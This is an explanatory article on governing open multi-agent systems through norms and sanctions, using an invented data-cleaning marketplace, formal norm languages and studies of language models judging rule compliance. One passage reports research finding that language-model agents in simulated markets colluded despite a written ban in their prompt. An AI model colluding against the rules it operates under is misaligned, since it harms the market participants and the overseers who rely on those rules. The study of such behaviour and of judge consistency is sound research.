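# Norms and Sanctions for Governing Autonomous Agents in Open Systems

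## What are norms and sanctions in an open system, and why are violations allowed to happen?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, which may be programs or people, that each decide for themselves what to do and whose actions affect one another. If one team writes all the agents, it can get good behaviour by writing good agents. Norms and sanctions are a way to govern the harder case, in which no single team writes them all. Researchers call a system *open* when agents of unknown design and ownership can enter and leave it. Electronic markets are the usual example. In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt also give dispute resolution and negotiation as examples, and warn that members of such societies may fail to conform to the norms or choose not to.

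The agents in an open system are *heterogeneous*, meaning that different designers built them, with different goals and internal workings. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues point out in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* that outsiders may therefore know nothing of an agent's internal states and operations. In that case, an operator can observe only the agent's behaviour. *Towards Preventive Control for Open MAS* (multi-agent systems) narrows this further, to the messages that agents exchange, and adds that no central authority can control all the agents.

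An invented marketplace illustrates the remaining terms. Firms with messy customer records (duplicate entries, misspelt names, dates in four formats) send buying agents to it. Other firms send selling agents, which clean the files for a fee. The operator registers the agents, carries their messages and transfers payments, but it did not write the agents and cannot inspect their internal workings. Its one published rule is that sellers may not keep or pass on client data. Separately, seller A promises buyer B a cleaned file by noon.

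The operator's rule is a *norm*, a standard of behaviour that applies to whoever plays a given role. It bound sellers before A arrived and will bind sellers who arrive after A leaves. Norms include obligations as well as prohibitions. A's promise is a *commitment*, something one particular agent (the debtor) owes another (the creditor), usually because it promised or agreed to it. A can honour either the norm or the commitment without honouring the other. It keeps its promise but breaks the norm if it returns the file at eleven and keeps a copy, whereas returning the file at three and deleting everything breaks the promise but complies with the norm.

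A *sanction* is a reaction to a violation or to compliance, meant to promote compliance. Rewards count as sanctions, but the word by itself usually means a penalty, such as a fine, a suspended account or a bad rating. Before anyone can impose a sanction, a *monitor* must observe an agent's behaviour and judge whether it violated a norm. The monitor may be a program that scans traffic, an institution such as the market's disputes office, or a rival seller.

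In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues argue that a software agent in commerce represents a person or organisation, its principal, who bears the consequences of what the agent does. They compare this to a business owner who has an accountant prepare a government filing. The owner remains answerable for the filing unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. A fine on seller A is therefore a fine on the firm that runs A. Even if the program itself does not respond to fines, the sanction can work if the loss matters enough to the firm that it repairs or withdraws the program.

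### Blocking a violation or responding to it

The operator can apply its rule in two ways. *Regimentation* makes violations impossible by design. *Enforcement* allows violations and responds to those that a monitor detects. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot introduced the distinction to this field in 1993. Noriega and colleagues, who call enforcement "regulation", say it aims to have agents choose not to violate a constraint even though they could.

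Dastani and colleagues illustrate both with a railway station. Gates that open only for ticket holders regiment the rule that travellers need a ticket. In a station without gates, everybody can walk onto the platform, and anyone caught without a ticket is fined. Their small programming language can express either arrangement, and their sample program uses both. A passenger starts outside the platform without a ticket and can enter the platform, buy a ticket or board the train. One rule classes being on the platform without a ticket as a violation, and a sanction rule imposes a fine of 10 euros for it. Another rule puts a special mark on any state in which the passenger is on the train without a ticket, and the language prevents states with that mark from occurring.

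When the passenger attempts an action, the system works out the state that would result, applies the rules to it and checks for the mark. If the mark is there, the system blocks the action. Otherwise the action goes through, along with any fine. A passenger who walks in without paying therefore ends up on the platform with a 10-euro fine, and then cannot board. Buying a ticket then clears the violation, because the system works out violations again after each action, but the fine stays.

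In their informal description of the same station, Dastani and colleagues punish boarding without a ticket with a higher fine, but in the program they block it. The standard of behaviour is the same in both versions, and the designer decides whether to enforce it by preventing violations or by fining them. The program makes enforcement look easier than it usually is, because it assumes that the system observes every action and automatically sanctions every violation, and few open systems come close to doing either.

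### Where to put the gate

A designer who wants to regiment a rule must still decide where to do it. Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, contrast rules built into the agents with rules imposed on the channel between them, where a trusted component can intercept their messages. Rules of the first kind include the inborn rules by which birds flock and the rules that a programmer or compiler writes into the processes a single program starts. Minsky (1991), in *The imposition of protocols over open distributed systems*, had already proposed an architecture of the second kind, in which every node applies one common law locally, whatever programs run there.

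The later paper applies the idea to a database that many clients share. A client may send a query only while it has a positive budget, and each query uses one unit. A designated regulator hands out budgets, and clients may give units to their peers. A single checkpoint in front of the database would become a bottleneck as the group grows, and its failure would stop everything, so Minsky and Ungureanu give each client its own *controller*, a trusted program that sits between the client and the network. All controllers carry the same law. Without needing any information about other clients, each one holds its client's budget where the client cannot alter it, subtracts a unit for every query and blocks queries when the budget is empty.

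These methods restrict an agent's owner in different ways. A rule inside the agent limits how the owner can design it, because somebody else must write the agent's code, or at least inspect it, and must look again whenever the owner changes it. That suits a close-knit group but is hardly an option in an open one, where membership shifts and the builders have never met. Interception doesn't restrict the agent's internal design. Minsky and Ungureanu assume nothing about how members of the group work and treat them purely as sources and targets of messages, so a person at a keyboard can take part on the same terms as a program. However, interception limits what the agent can do, so a client can't send one more query even if it has an excellent reason to.

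No one has to submit to a controller, either. Minsky and Ungureanu stress that participation is voluntary, but they observe that people may have little choice. If a database accepts only messages sent under the law, anyone who needs the database must accept the law. Similarly, a firm in the marketplace that dislikes the operator's controllers is free to find its customers elsewhere.

In computer science, "enforced" sometimes means regimented, so that the mechanism lets no breach through. Minsky and Ungureanu use the word this way when they state as a principle that a policy for an open group needs to be "enforced".

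### From social laws to breakable norms

Early work tended to make agents comply by design. In 1992 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed *social laws*, restrictions on behaviour that a designer works out for a whole society of agents. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) class these as internalised control. They contrast this with central control, which they think gravely endangers an agent's autonomy. Electronic institutions then moved the rules out of the agents and into the platform. The best-known pair is ISLANDER, a framework for specifying such institutions, and AMELI, the platform that runs them. Dastani and colleagues point out that agents there can never violate a norm. Another system of the period, S-MOISE+, permitted violations but had no built-in response to them.

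A design that treats violations as impossible has no instructions for handling them when they happen. Boella and colleagues quote John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, who complained in 1993 that specifications of computer systems often just ruled out illegal behaviour, although designers badly needed to specify what should happen when it occurred anyway.

The field that took up this complaint became known as *normative multi-agent systems*. It held an international symposium in 2005, and in 2006 Boella and colleagues defined its subject: a multi-agent system together with normative systems, in which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and the normative systems specify how, and how far, agents can change the norms. The definition allows for violations because agents can choose not to follow the norms. Boella and colleagues describe norms as soft constraints rather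 than hard ones, so the system has to monitor behaviour and apply sanctions. Three seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, in 2007, 2009 and 2012, led to a joint volume, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), whose opening chapter grounds the same view in social theory. On this account, norms do not physically constrain anybody because they belong to a social reality that exists by agreement, as money and ownership do.

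The reasons for leaving violations possible have to be practical, not just a matter of what the word "norm" means. Noriega and colleagues remark that a constraint nobody can break looks less like a norm and more like a law of physics. But a designer who cares only about results could reply that the marketplace needs exactly such a law, and that if the operator can make leaks impossible, it should do so, whatever the constraint is called.

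### Why leave violations possible?

The simplest reason violations are allowed is that the operator often cannot prevent them. Noriega and colleagues start from ordinary commerce, where nothing can physically stop a seller from failing to ship goods or a buyer from refusing to pay. They connect this to a boundary in every such system between what exists inside the computational system, which the designer can regiment, and what exists in the world outside, which the designer can only make rules about. For example, a bank can prevent an account from going into overdraft, but it cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

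A controller can prevent only some violations of the data-cleaning norm. If A tries to send B's file to another agent through the market's own channels, the controller could in principle recognise the file and block it. It can't intercept the file if A sends it by another route, or if A keeps a copy on its own disk and sends no message. It also can't make A clean the file by noon, because it can block actions but not force them.

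Even where the system could block an act, it may not recognise the act in time. A seller that opens a client's file to clean it makes the same first moves as one that opens it to copy it. In *Practical run-time norm enforcement with bounded lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study *guards*, functions that restrict what agents can do as the system runs. They prove that some norms cannot be enforced by any guard, even one with unlimited computing power to reason about future events. They then ask which norms a guard can enforce if it looks only a fixed distance ahead, as any real guard must. The distance matters because by five to twelve, A may have no action left that would finish the job on time. A guard against lateness would have had to stop A from accepting the job at nine, which would have required knowing then how long the file takes to clean.

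Checking everybody beforehand also takes time. In the station example of Dastani and colleagues, the designers leave out individual checks at the platform because they prefer some fare-dodging to queues at the entrance. An operator that examined each outgoing message for traces of client data would face the same trade-off, since it would delay honest sellers in order to catch dishonest ones.

There are also violations that a sensible operator would welcome. Suppose A returns B's cleaned file at eleven and, against the norm, has not yet deleted its copy. At half past eleven B's storage fails and destroys both the original and the cleaned version, leaving A's copy as the only one. If the market had automatically wiped sellers' disks on delivery, the data would be gone. Because deletion was only required by a norm, A can return the file, and whoever judges the case can decide not to impose a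 sanction. Noriega and colleagues note that a system may do worse because its agents comply, if the regulation is excessive or wrong. They recommend that designers treat some violations as a sign that the norm needs to change, and respond by revising the rules rather than sanctioning the agent. Regimentation prevents these violations, so designers lose that evidence.

This argument is limited because an agent that can break a norm for good reasons can also break it for bad ones. Someone has to be able to tell a justified violation from a convenient excuse. For example, a seller who kept a copy in order to sell it would probably also cite the risk of disk failure.

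### Why block some of them anyway?

Sanctions come after the act, and some acts cannot be undone. If A passes B's customer records to a broker, the operator can fine A's owner, expel A and pay B compensation, but the broker will still have the records. A sanction can prevent this sort of harm only by deterring the agent beforehand. It fails if the gain is larger than the fine or the owner expects to escape it. Minsky and Ungureanu are mainly concerned with violations that come from a bug in an agent's code or from its ignorance of the law. A penalty cannot deter a bug that nobody has found yet, but a controller will stop the bug's effects the first time they occur.

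Enforcement also has preconditions that regimentation can often do without. The monitor has to detect the violation, and Noriega and colleagues add that it has to be able to identify the agents, since otherwise it has no legitimate basis for saying which one disobeyed. In an open system, the violator may leave before anyone notices or come back under a new name. Strangers also have little reason to trust one another to behave well, and Minsky and Ungureanu argue that a law that everyone's messages must obey gives them one.

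Another form of regimentation takes little effort where it applies. Noriega and colleagues describe OCeAN, a model of open interaction systems in which an agent without the *institutional power* to perform an action may attempt it, but the attempt is void. An unregistered agent can announce that it sells B's cleaning job to a third party, but the announcement has no effect because only a registered seller's words count as a sale in that market. This works for acts that take effect only if others recognise them, such as bids, sales and appointments. It does not work for copying a file, because the copy exists whether or not the market recognises it.

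The case for blocking is therefore strongest where the harm is grave and irreversible and the act passes through something the operator controls. Dastani and colleagues make a similar division in their station example, using a fine for the lesser violation on the platform and a gate for the more serious one on the train. But a gate can fail, and Noriega and colleagues say that full control over the underlying infrastructure is arguably never achieved in practice. Minsky and Ungureanu leave malicious violations, as opposed to accidental ones, to separate work on security. Blocking an act without also having a norm against it would be imprudent, since somebody may still get through.

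eBay is a present-day platform on which agents of many owners meet, if one counts human traders as agents alongside programs, as Noriega and colleagues do. It combines the two approaches. The company gives participants their identities and runs the software through which sellers open auctions and buyers bid, so it can determine which bids came in time and who won. It cannot reach into a seller's warehouse and post the parcel. For that it depends on rules, and on what happens to people who break them. Before the Web, Noriega and colleagues recall, strangers traded over Usenet with no marketplace between them. The rules against cheating applied there just as much, but nobody had a ready means to enforce them.

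The operator of the data-cleaning market is in much the same position as eBay. It can refuse to release a client's file to an agent that has not won the job, and it can make payments impossible to forge. It could also require sellers to clean the data on its own machines and release files only to the client. That would regiment most of the data norm, but every firm would have to run its software on the operator's machines and perhaps reveal its methods. Many firms would refuse, and the market would be smaller and less open. If the operator instead blocks only the violations that pass through its own channels and lets sellers work on their own machines, it can only try to find out afterwards whether A deleted B's file.

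## How can right and wrong be defined for agents built by different designers?

If the operator can only find out afterwards what seller A did with B's file, it needs a definition of wrongdoing that it can apply without looking inside A. The rule "Sellers must not intend to misuse client data" would not work, because a seller may be a short script, a language model or a clerk at a keyboard, and "intend" does not mean the same thing for all three. It may mean nothing for the script. Where an agent does have something like intentions, the operator would have to rely on its owner's account of them.

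In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh argues that an agent acts on its beliefs, but whether it complies with a norm depends only on how it deals with others. Private behaviour that affects nobody else falls outside the norms. His main case is the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $400 million project through which laboratories, teachers and members of the public share underwater vehicles, sensors and data. The project was to run for thirty years, and Singh expected nearly all of its technology to be obsolete before the end. A standard that depended on how one kind of program works would become obsolete when that program did.

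The rule must also bind sellers who join later, so it refers to a role rather than to named agents. Singh describes each role by a *façade*, which consists of the qualifications an agent needs to play the role, the privileges it gains and the liabilities it takes on. For example, a seller might need a registered owner, gain the right to bid for jobs, and accept the ban on passing data on.

A fairly subtle standard can be defined using events alone. In *Governing Agents on the Web*, Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues (2023) give the example of allocating donated organs, where hospitals' agents negotiate over offers and may be tempted to cheat. Their fairness rule constrains the messages a hospital may send. Once a hospital has requested an organ and received an offer with match quality Q1, it must never confirm another offer for the same request with a lower quality Q2. Checking this rule doesn't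 require knowing why a hospital preferred the worse match. The institution does have to define match quality, though, and Charpenay and colleagues concede that the best match depends on many factors that change over time.

The log shows the same event whether a seller's program leaks a file through a bug or the seller sells the file, but a lawyer might object that these are different acts. The usual answer is to define violations without reference to intention and to consider the circumstances when deciding on the response. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher who has agreed not to publish results alone tells the press about a severe algae bloom hidden beneath the surface of a bay. The researcher has broken the prohibition but is absolved in the sanctioning process because public health and safety required the disclosure. Noriega and colleagues likewise separate infraction from guilt.

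### The parts of a machine-readable norm

A program that checks conduct against a norm needs a definition that states who must comply, to whom they owe compliance, what they must or must not do, which event triggers the requirement, how long they have, and what happens if they fail. The operator's published rule that sellers may not keep or pass on client data states only some of these things.

Chopra and Singh, in *Custard* (2016), offer a language for filling in the rest. One of their examples is a company that stores patients' health records and forbids anyone who obtains a record from forwarding it. The marketplace ban on passing data on has nearly the same form:

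```
prohibition  NoPassingOn  seller by operator
create       Released
violate      PassedOn
```

The top line gives the type of norm, its name, the party it binds and the party that imposes it. `Released` and `PassedOn` are kinds of event in the market's log. Every entry has a time and an identifying number, and a `PassedOn` entry refers back to the release of the same file, so A is not held responsible for what another seller did with another file. When B releases a file to A, this creates a prohibition on A, and a matching `PassedOn` event violates it. The listing has no time limit, so the prohibition does not expire.

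The ban on keeping data is harder to write, because it is really a duty to delete, and a duty needs a deadline. Custard has no keyword for a general obligation, so the designer must write it as a commitment that each seller takes on with the role:

```
commitment   DeleteCopy  seller to operator
create       Released
detach       Returned
discharge    Deleted [ , Returned + 1]
```

The `detach` line holds the event that puts the duty into force, here the return of the cleaned file, and the `discharge` line holds the event that fulfils it. The brackets contain the time limit, here one hour. The published rule gave no time limit, so on a strict reading A was in breach as soon as it returned the file at eleven. With an hour's grace, the copy that rescued B's data at half past eleven would have been lawful. A human reader might assume a reasonable deadline, but the designer has to specify one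 for the program.

In both listings, sellers owe compliance to the operator, but the designer could have named the client instead. On Chopra and Singh's account, the party owed compliance is entitled to demand an explanation, and in Singh's scheme it can also release the other party from the duty. B can therefore let A keep a backup only if A owes the duty to delete to B rather than to the operator.

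A compiler turns Custard listings into database queries, which find, for example, every instance of a norm that an agent has violated. Chopra and Singh report that even a simple listing yields queries about ten times as long, which would be slow and error-prone to write by hand. The queries depend entirely on the log, so a query will return A as a violator if A deletes the file but no `Deleted` entry appears in time, and it will return nothing if A passes the file on by an unrecorded route.

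### Singh's five types of norm

Singh gives all norms one form: Norm(subject, object, context, antecedent, consequent). The *subject* is the party on whom the norm focuses, and the *object* is the party with respect to whom it arises. The *context* is the organisation in which it holds. The *antecedent* is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the *consequent* is the state of affairs that the norm requires, permits or forbids. The marketplace ban becomes:

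Prohibition(A, operator, market, B has released the file to A, A passes the file on).

Singh uses "norm" for all five types, including commitments. A narrower sense of the word covers the operator's rule but not A's promise to B. The five types have the same slots but differ in what makes them satisfied or violated when they end.

| Type | Example in the marketplace | Satisfied if | Violated if |
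|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A promises B that, once B has sent the file, A will return it clean by noon | the consequent holds | the antecedent holds and the consequent does not |
| Authorization | B lets A open the file between nine and noon | both hold | the consequent holds without the antecedent: A opens the file at three |
| Prohibition | the operator forbids A to pass on a released file | the antecedent holds and the consequent does not | both hold |
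| Sanction | the operator will suspend A if A passes the file on | both hold | never |
| Power | the operator enables A, once registered, to accept jobs by announcing it | both hold | the antecedent holds, but A's attempt fails |

In the row for sanctions, nobody violates the norm if A passes the file on and the operator does nothing, because the norm describes what the operator would do to A but does not oblige the operator to do it. To make the response obligatory, a designer has to add another norm. Singh's notation allows this because the antecedent of one norm can be the violation of another. For example, the market can commit to B that it will compensate B if A breaks its promise.

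Formal notation does not by itself remove disagreement about what counts as a violation. In Singh's scheme, an agent violates an authorization by acting outside its permission. In Chopra and Singh's, the authorizing party violates it by blocking someone it has authorized, though they assume that access controls prevent such blocking. The two schemes define the violation differently even though they share an author, so anyone who publishes norms in such a notation also has to publish the definitions of its types.

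Singh's rule of thumb is to use authorizations for what happens inside the organisation's own systems, where access controls can regiment them, and prohibitions for what happens outside. Nothing can regiment the prohibitions there, so each one needs a sanction.

### The life cycle of one norm instance

The operator publishes a *schema*, a norm stated in general terms. Each released file creates a separate *instance* of that norm, with its own parties and dates. A seller that cleans a thousand files is subject to a thousand instances of the ban, and may have violated three of them.

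Singh (2015), in the slides for a talk with the same title as his article, traces a hospital commitment with time limits. By taking charge of a patient, a nurse commits to a physician to resuscitate the patient if necessary. The commitment is then *active* but only *conditional*. If no cardiac event above a set threshold occurs within 180 minutes, it expires. If one does, the commitment is *in force*, and the nurse satisfies it by resuscitating the patient within five minutes and otherwise violates it.

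The parties can also change a norm instance during its lifetime. In Singh's article, the party that owes the behaviour may delegate it to another party. The original norm is then *pending*, and becomes active again if the delegate fails. The party that owes the behaviour may also cancel the norm, at the risk of a violation. The other party may release it from the norm or assign the claim to a third party.

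Systems differ on whether a violation can be cleared. In the station program of Dastani and colleagues, a late ticket clears it. Chopra and Singh prove a property they call *stability*, which means that once a norm instance is violated, it stays violated. This seems right for leaked data, since no later act undoes the leak. For a late delivery, the operator may still want to record that the file arrived, and Custard treats the arrival as a separate event from the violation.

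### ABDICO

Social scientists use a different notation, which starts from rules that people have already written. Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised the *Institutional Grammar* in the 1990s to break rules into parts, and Christopher Frantz and Saba Siddiki later revised it. *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for encoding rules in this grammar, notes that researchers mostly apply the grammar to legal texts, although it is also meant for informal and unwritten rules. Its components are abbreviated as *ABDICO*: attribute, object, deontic, aim, condition and or-else. The *attribute* is the actor, the *deontic* is the "must", "may" or "must not", and the *aim* is the action. In this form the marketplace ban reads: sellers (attribute) must not (deontic) pass on (aim) client data (object) after a client has released it to them (condition), or else the operator suspends their account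 (or-else).

| Part of the norm | Singh's scheme | ABDICO |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds: sellers | subject | attribute |
| To whom they owe it: the operator | object | no slot of its own |
| What they must not do: pass on client data | type and consequent | deontic, aim and object |
| Trigger: a client releases a file | antecedent | condition |
| Time limit, if any | inside the antecedent or consequent | condition |
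| What follows a violation: suspension | a separate sanction norm | or-else |

"Object" means a party in Singh's scheme, but in ABDICO it means whatever the action affects, in this case the data. ABDICO's grammar suits an operator that wants to find the gaps in a prose rulebook. An empty or-else, for instance, means that nobody has decided what happens to a violator. The grammar is less helpful for working out who may complain or grant a waiver, which the designer has to specify under Singh's scheme.

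### Institutional facts

The listings above treat `PassedOn` as an event that either happened or did not. Whether a transfer of bytes from one machine to another counts as passing on client data depends on a rule. Such rules are called *constitutive* because they create the facts to which other norms refer. The philosopher John Searle gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C", where X is a *brute fact*, such as a message or a movement of goods, and Y is an *institutional fact*, such as a sale. Noriega and colleagues give the example of an auction, where naming a price counts as a commitment to pay it. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) has a separate template for constitutive statements, which must contain the thing being defined, the function that defines it, and the context.

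The marketplace operator has to specify whether A passes on a file by storing it with a cloud company or by hiring a subcontractor to clean half of it, and whether summary statistics drawn from B's records count as client data. Without these definitions, two honest sellers could interpret the prohibition differently, even if it is written in a fully formal language.

Constitutive rules also explain how an agent can do something it is not allowed to do. The unregistered agents described earlier lacked the institutional power to sell, so their sales were void. Singh describes the reverse case, a system administrator who has the power to admit members, because creating an account counts as admission, but who is forbidden to use it without the membership department's approval. If the administrator creates an account anyway, the newcomer becomes a member, but the administrator has violated a prohibition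 and the organisation may later revoke the account. A designer who assumed that forbidden actions have no effect could not represent this case.

### Conflicts between norms

Suppose the operator adds a norm that sellers must keep a full record of each job for a month, in case of disputes. If the record has to include the client's file, no seller can obey both this norm and the one requiring them to delete the file within an hour. Noriega and colleagues treat such contradictions as a threat to the integrity of the whole system and recommend testing for them before it opens. Reasoning software can do some of this testing if the norms are written in a suitable logic. Norms with deadlines are harder to test because a deadlock may depend on the order and timing of events, and the system usually has to deal with it while running.

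Singh adds two checks. The first is that no agent should be prohibited from doing what it has committed to do, which would flag A's promise to B of a thirty-day backup. The second is that whoever is supposed to impose a sanction must have the power and the authorization to do so. Some conflicts are only apparent. Suppose B lets A open the file while B is online, and separately lets A open it while B is online or has left written consent. Singh holds that A may act on the written consent, because the wider authorization covers it even though the narrower one does not.

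Real conflicts need a rule of priority. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reviews how American law settles them. One method is a hierarchy, in which federal law prevails over state law. Another, the *irreconcilability canon*, gives effect to neither of two truly contradictory provisions adopted at the same time. A hierarchy looks better for the marketplace because the operator can declare that deletion outranks record-keeping, whereas the canon would cancel both duties and leave clients' data unprotected.

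Norms can also leave gaps. If no norm mentions training a model on clients' files, whether A may do it depends on a default rule. Noriega and colleagues describe systems in which agents may do anything that no norm prohibits, and systems in which they may do only what some norm permits. Sellers who assumed different defaults could disagree about what is allowed even if they interpreted every norm the same way.

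### Norms in plain language

This drafting takes work because someone has to foresee the relevant events, define them and encode each norm by hand. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) argue in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* that this has kept formal approaches within simplified environments. Language models could reduce this work by allowing norms to be published in ordinary prose that the agents and the monitor read.

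Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether models can recognise norms and how people respond when others follow or break them. They chose five everyday norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a line, being punctual, and offering a seat to the elderly. For each norm, GPT-4o wrote six stories of about a hundred words. In two, a character follows the norm, with or without praise. In three, a character breaks it, and a bystander does nothing, gives gentle advice or scolds. The sixth illustrates a *metanorm*, a norm about responding to violations: somebody punishes both the violator and the bystanders who failed to punish the violator. GPT-4o then turned all thirty stories into four-panel comic strips.

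Five models answered eight questions about each story and each strip, such as what the norm was, whether anyone broke it, and whether anyone punished those who did not punish. Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers, and outside evaluators who checked two of the five scenarios agreed with them almost entirely. On average, the models got 95.33 per cent right on text and 83.58 per cent on images. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75 per cent on text and 92.5 per cent on images, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92 and 76.66 per cent. Across text and images, the median accuracy was 95.8 per cent for stories of violation, 90.6 per cent for stories of compliance and 75 per cent for metanorms.

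Newer models have replaced all five, so the scores matter less than the kind of task. The prompt did not state the norms, but they appear countless times in any model's training data, so a model could succeed by recognising a familiar custom. An agent entering the marketplace has to apply an unfamiliar rule with particular definitions and deadlines, often to ambiguous conduct. The weak result on metanorms is a concern there, because working out who failed to respond to whose violation takes several steps of reasoning even in a hundred-word story.

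### Does a shared text give a shared standard?

Agents and monitors can read the same published text and still apply different standards. The best evidence on this comes from rulebooks that companies write for AI assistants. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's entire published specification to three models from different companies, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each whether particular responses complied. Any two of the models agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

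Another result from Zhang and colleagues shows more clearly how this affects a count of violations. Among the scenarios where the answers of the five OpenAI models they tested diverged most, all five models failed to comply in 9.7 per cent if a majority of the three judges had to object to a response, and in 49.4 per cent if one objection was enough. The text and the conduct were the same in both counts. They had designed the scenarios to force a choice between competing values, so routine cases should produce more agreement, but routine cases are not the ones that reach a disputes office.

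Vague wording explains part of the disagreement. He et al. had five smaller open models judge real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for its model Claude, one rule at a time. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. One of the two rules with the most dissent, in over 85 per cent of conversations, required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Norms for agents of unknown design should avoid mentioning inner states such as desires, but one rule is thin evidence that such wording caused the dissent.

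They then told the judges how to read the five most disputed rules, for instance narrowly by the wording or broadly by the purpose. Without such guidance, disagreement was at or near its highest for all five. Many reading strategies reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did on others. Such guidance is also limited in principle, because rules of interpretation are themselves written in general terms and need interpreting too, a point *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The article recommends adding human decisions on varied cases to illustrate each principle. For the marketplace, a dozen decided disputes about subcontractors and cloud storage might settle more questions than another page of definitions.

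A single judge would stop the monitors from contradicting one another, but it might still apply a rule inconsistently. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) compared how six models applied a rule alone and as part of a set of 57. In one case, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given the whole set. Depending on the model, 64.9 to 78.9 per cent of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, almost always towards leniency.

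Liao and colleagues also compared each model's verdict on the whole set of rules with the verdict implied by its separate judgments. The two conflicted in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of scenarios with two rules and 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Some of that rise is expected, because 57 separate judgments give 57 chances to find a violation by mistake. The shift on individual rules is harder to explain, but it does not show which verdict is correct, since a judge that sees one rule alone may be too strict. Making the judge go through every rule in turn helped three models and made two worse. Retraining the judge or rewriting the rules reduced the inconsistency.

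Adding a norm about punctuality to a formal system does not change the query for leaked files, but when a language model is the judge, the new norm may weaken the norm against leaking files without anybody having decided that it should. An operator that publishes only the text of its norms has therefore not published the full standard. It also needs to settle which model judges, whether that model sees the norms singly or together, and whose decision is final. An operator could sensibly formalise what the platform can log, such as deliveries and deadlines, and leave questions such as whether A cleaned the file competently to prose norms and a named judge.

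An agent can understand a norm without obeying it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that a written ban in the prompt did not reliably reduce collusion in simulated markets, but an enforced, public, machine-readable rulebook did. Since the two conditions differed in enforcement as well as format, the result is not evidence that models understand formal norms better than norms written in ordinary language.

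### Who sets the norm, and what a newcomer must be told

The operator wrote the marketplace rule, but an open system can also let its members write rules. Noriega and colleagues distinguish norms that a designer sets in advance from norms that agents adopt while the system runs, for instance by choosing a type of contract with its own terms. They allow norms to be decided by a central authority or democratically, and they include norms about how to change norms.

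In Singh's scheme, the ability to create norms for others is itself a power, so somebody must have conferred it. The chain of powers ends in an outermost organisation, which defines members' identities and the basic rules for everyone inside. A kind of consent justifies that organisation's authority. A norm arises from an act of the party it burdens, or from a series of acts that leads back to an act by that party, and A accepted a seller's liabilities by taking on that role. This consent is weak if the market has no rival. Singh partly makes up for this by treating the organisation as a party with its own duties, such as keeping members' private information safe. Charpenay and colleagues add that if the institution takes part as an identifiable agent, others can question its decisions, and their disputes may lead it to revise the norms.

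Changes to the rules raise the same issue. Two of Singh's laboratories can amend an agreement between them only if both accept the change. If they cannot agree, the laboratory that proposed the change may end the agreement under its existing terms. A market with thousands of sellers could hardly wait for every seller to agree, so its members need to know from the start who can amend the rules and how much notice they will get.

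To inform newcomers, Charpenay and colleagues suggest that the institution publish its norms on a server that agents check from time to time. The institution could also require agents to know the latest version before it grants them the certificate they need to do business. This avoids rebuilding every agent whenever a norm changes, but it works only for agents that already have the vocabulary, since an agent with no notion of a certificate cannot ask for one. A new seller therefore needs the market's definitions as well as its prohibitions, the default for acts that no norm mentions, the sanctions, and the procedure by which it will be judged.

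An agent also needs to know which duties still apply after it leaves the system. Noriega and colleagues mention that a system may refuse to let an agent leave while it has outstanding obligations. In Singh's scheme, giving up a role ends some of its norms but not necessarily all. The ban on passing on B's file must continue after A leaves, or A could escape it by closing its account.

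## How does a sanction for breaking a norm differ from a sanction for breaking a commitment?

Suppose seller A promises to return B's cleaned file by noon but returns it at three. A and B can settle the delay between themselves with a small refund. Suppose A then sells a copy of the file to a broker, although the market's norm forbids sellers to pass on client data. A and B cannot settle this breach privately, because A owed that duty to the operator and every other client of the market relies on the rule. A may end up paying money in either case, but a single list of fines would not reflect this difference.

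| Question | A returns the file three hours late | A passes the file on |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the duty come from? | A's promise to B | the operator's rule for all sellers |
| Whom does the breach wrong? | B | the operator, B, and the people in B's records |
| Who may waive the duty? | B | the operator |
| Who sets the sanction, and when? | A and B, when they agree on the job | the operator, before A joins |
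| Does the sanction repair or deter? | mostly repairs: a refund can cover B's loss | mostly deters: no payment recalls the data |
| Who may apply it? | B, by claiming the refund or rating A poorly | the operator, by a fine or suspension |

These are the ordinary answers, and a designer can depart from most of them.

### From the duty to the sanction

A chose the terms of its promise to deliver by noon and could have offered three o'clock instead, but it could not negotiate the data norm when it became a seller. Letia and Groza's *Agreeing on Defeasible Commitments* models commitments on contract law and separates gratuitous promises from several kinds of contract. The type of commitment can affect the remedy. If B paid extra for delivery by noon, A can refund the extra, but if A offered noon as a favour, A has nothing obvious to refund.

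The party to whom A owes a duty may not be the one harmed when A breaches it. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, separates the creditor from the beneficiary, citing a Japanese view that people repay a debt to their parents by caring for their own children. He then treats the two roles as one for practical purposes. This simplification works for the late file, where B holds both roles, but not for the leak, where the operator is the creditor and the harm falls on B and B's customers. If A pays a fine to the operator, B receives nothing unless the rules also provide for compensation.

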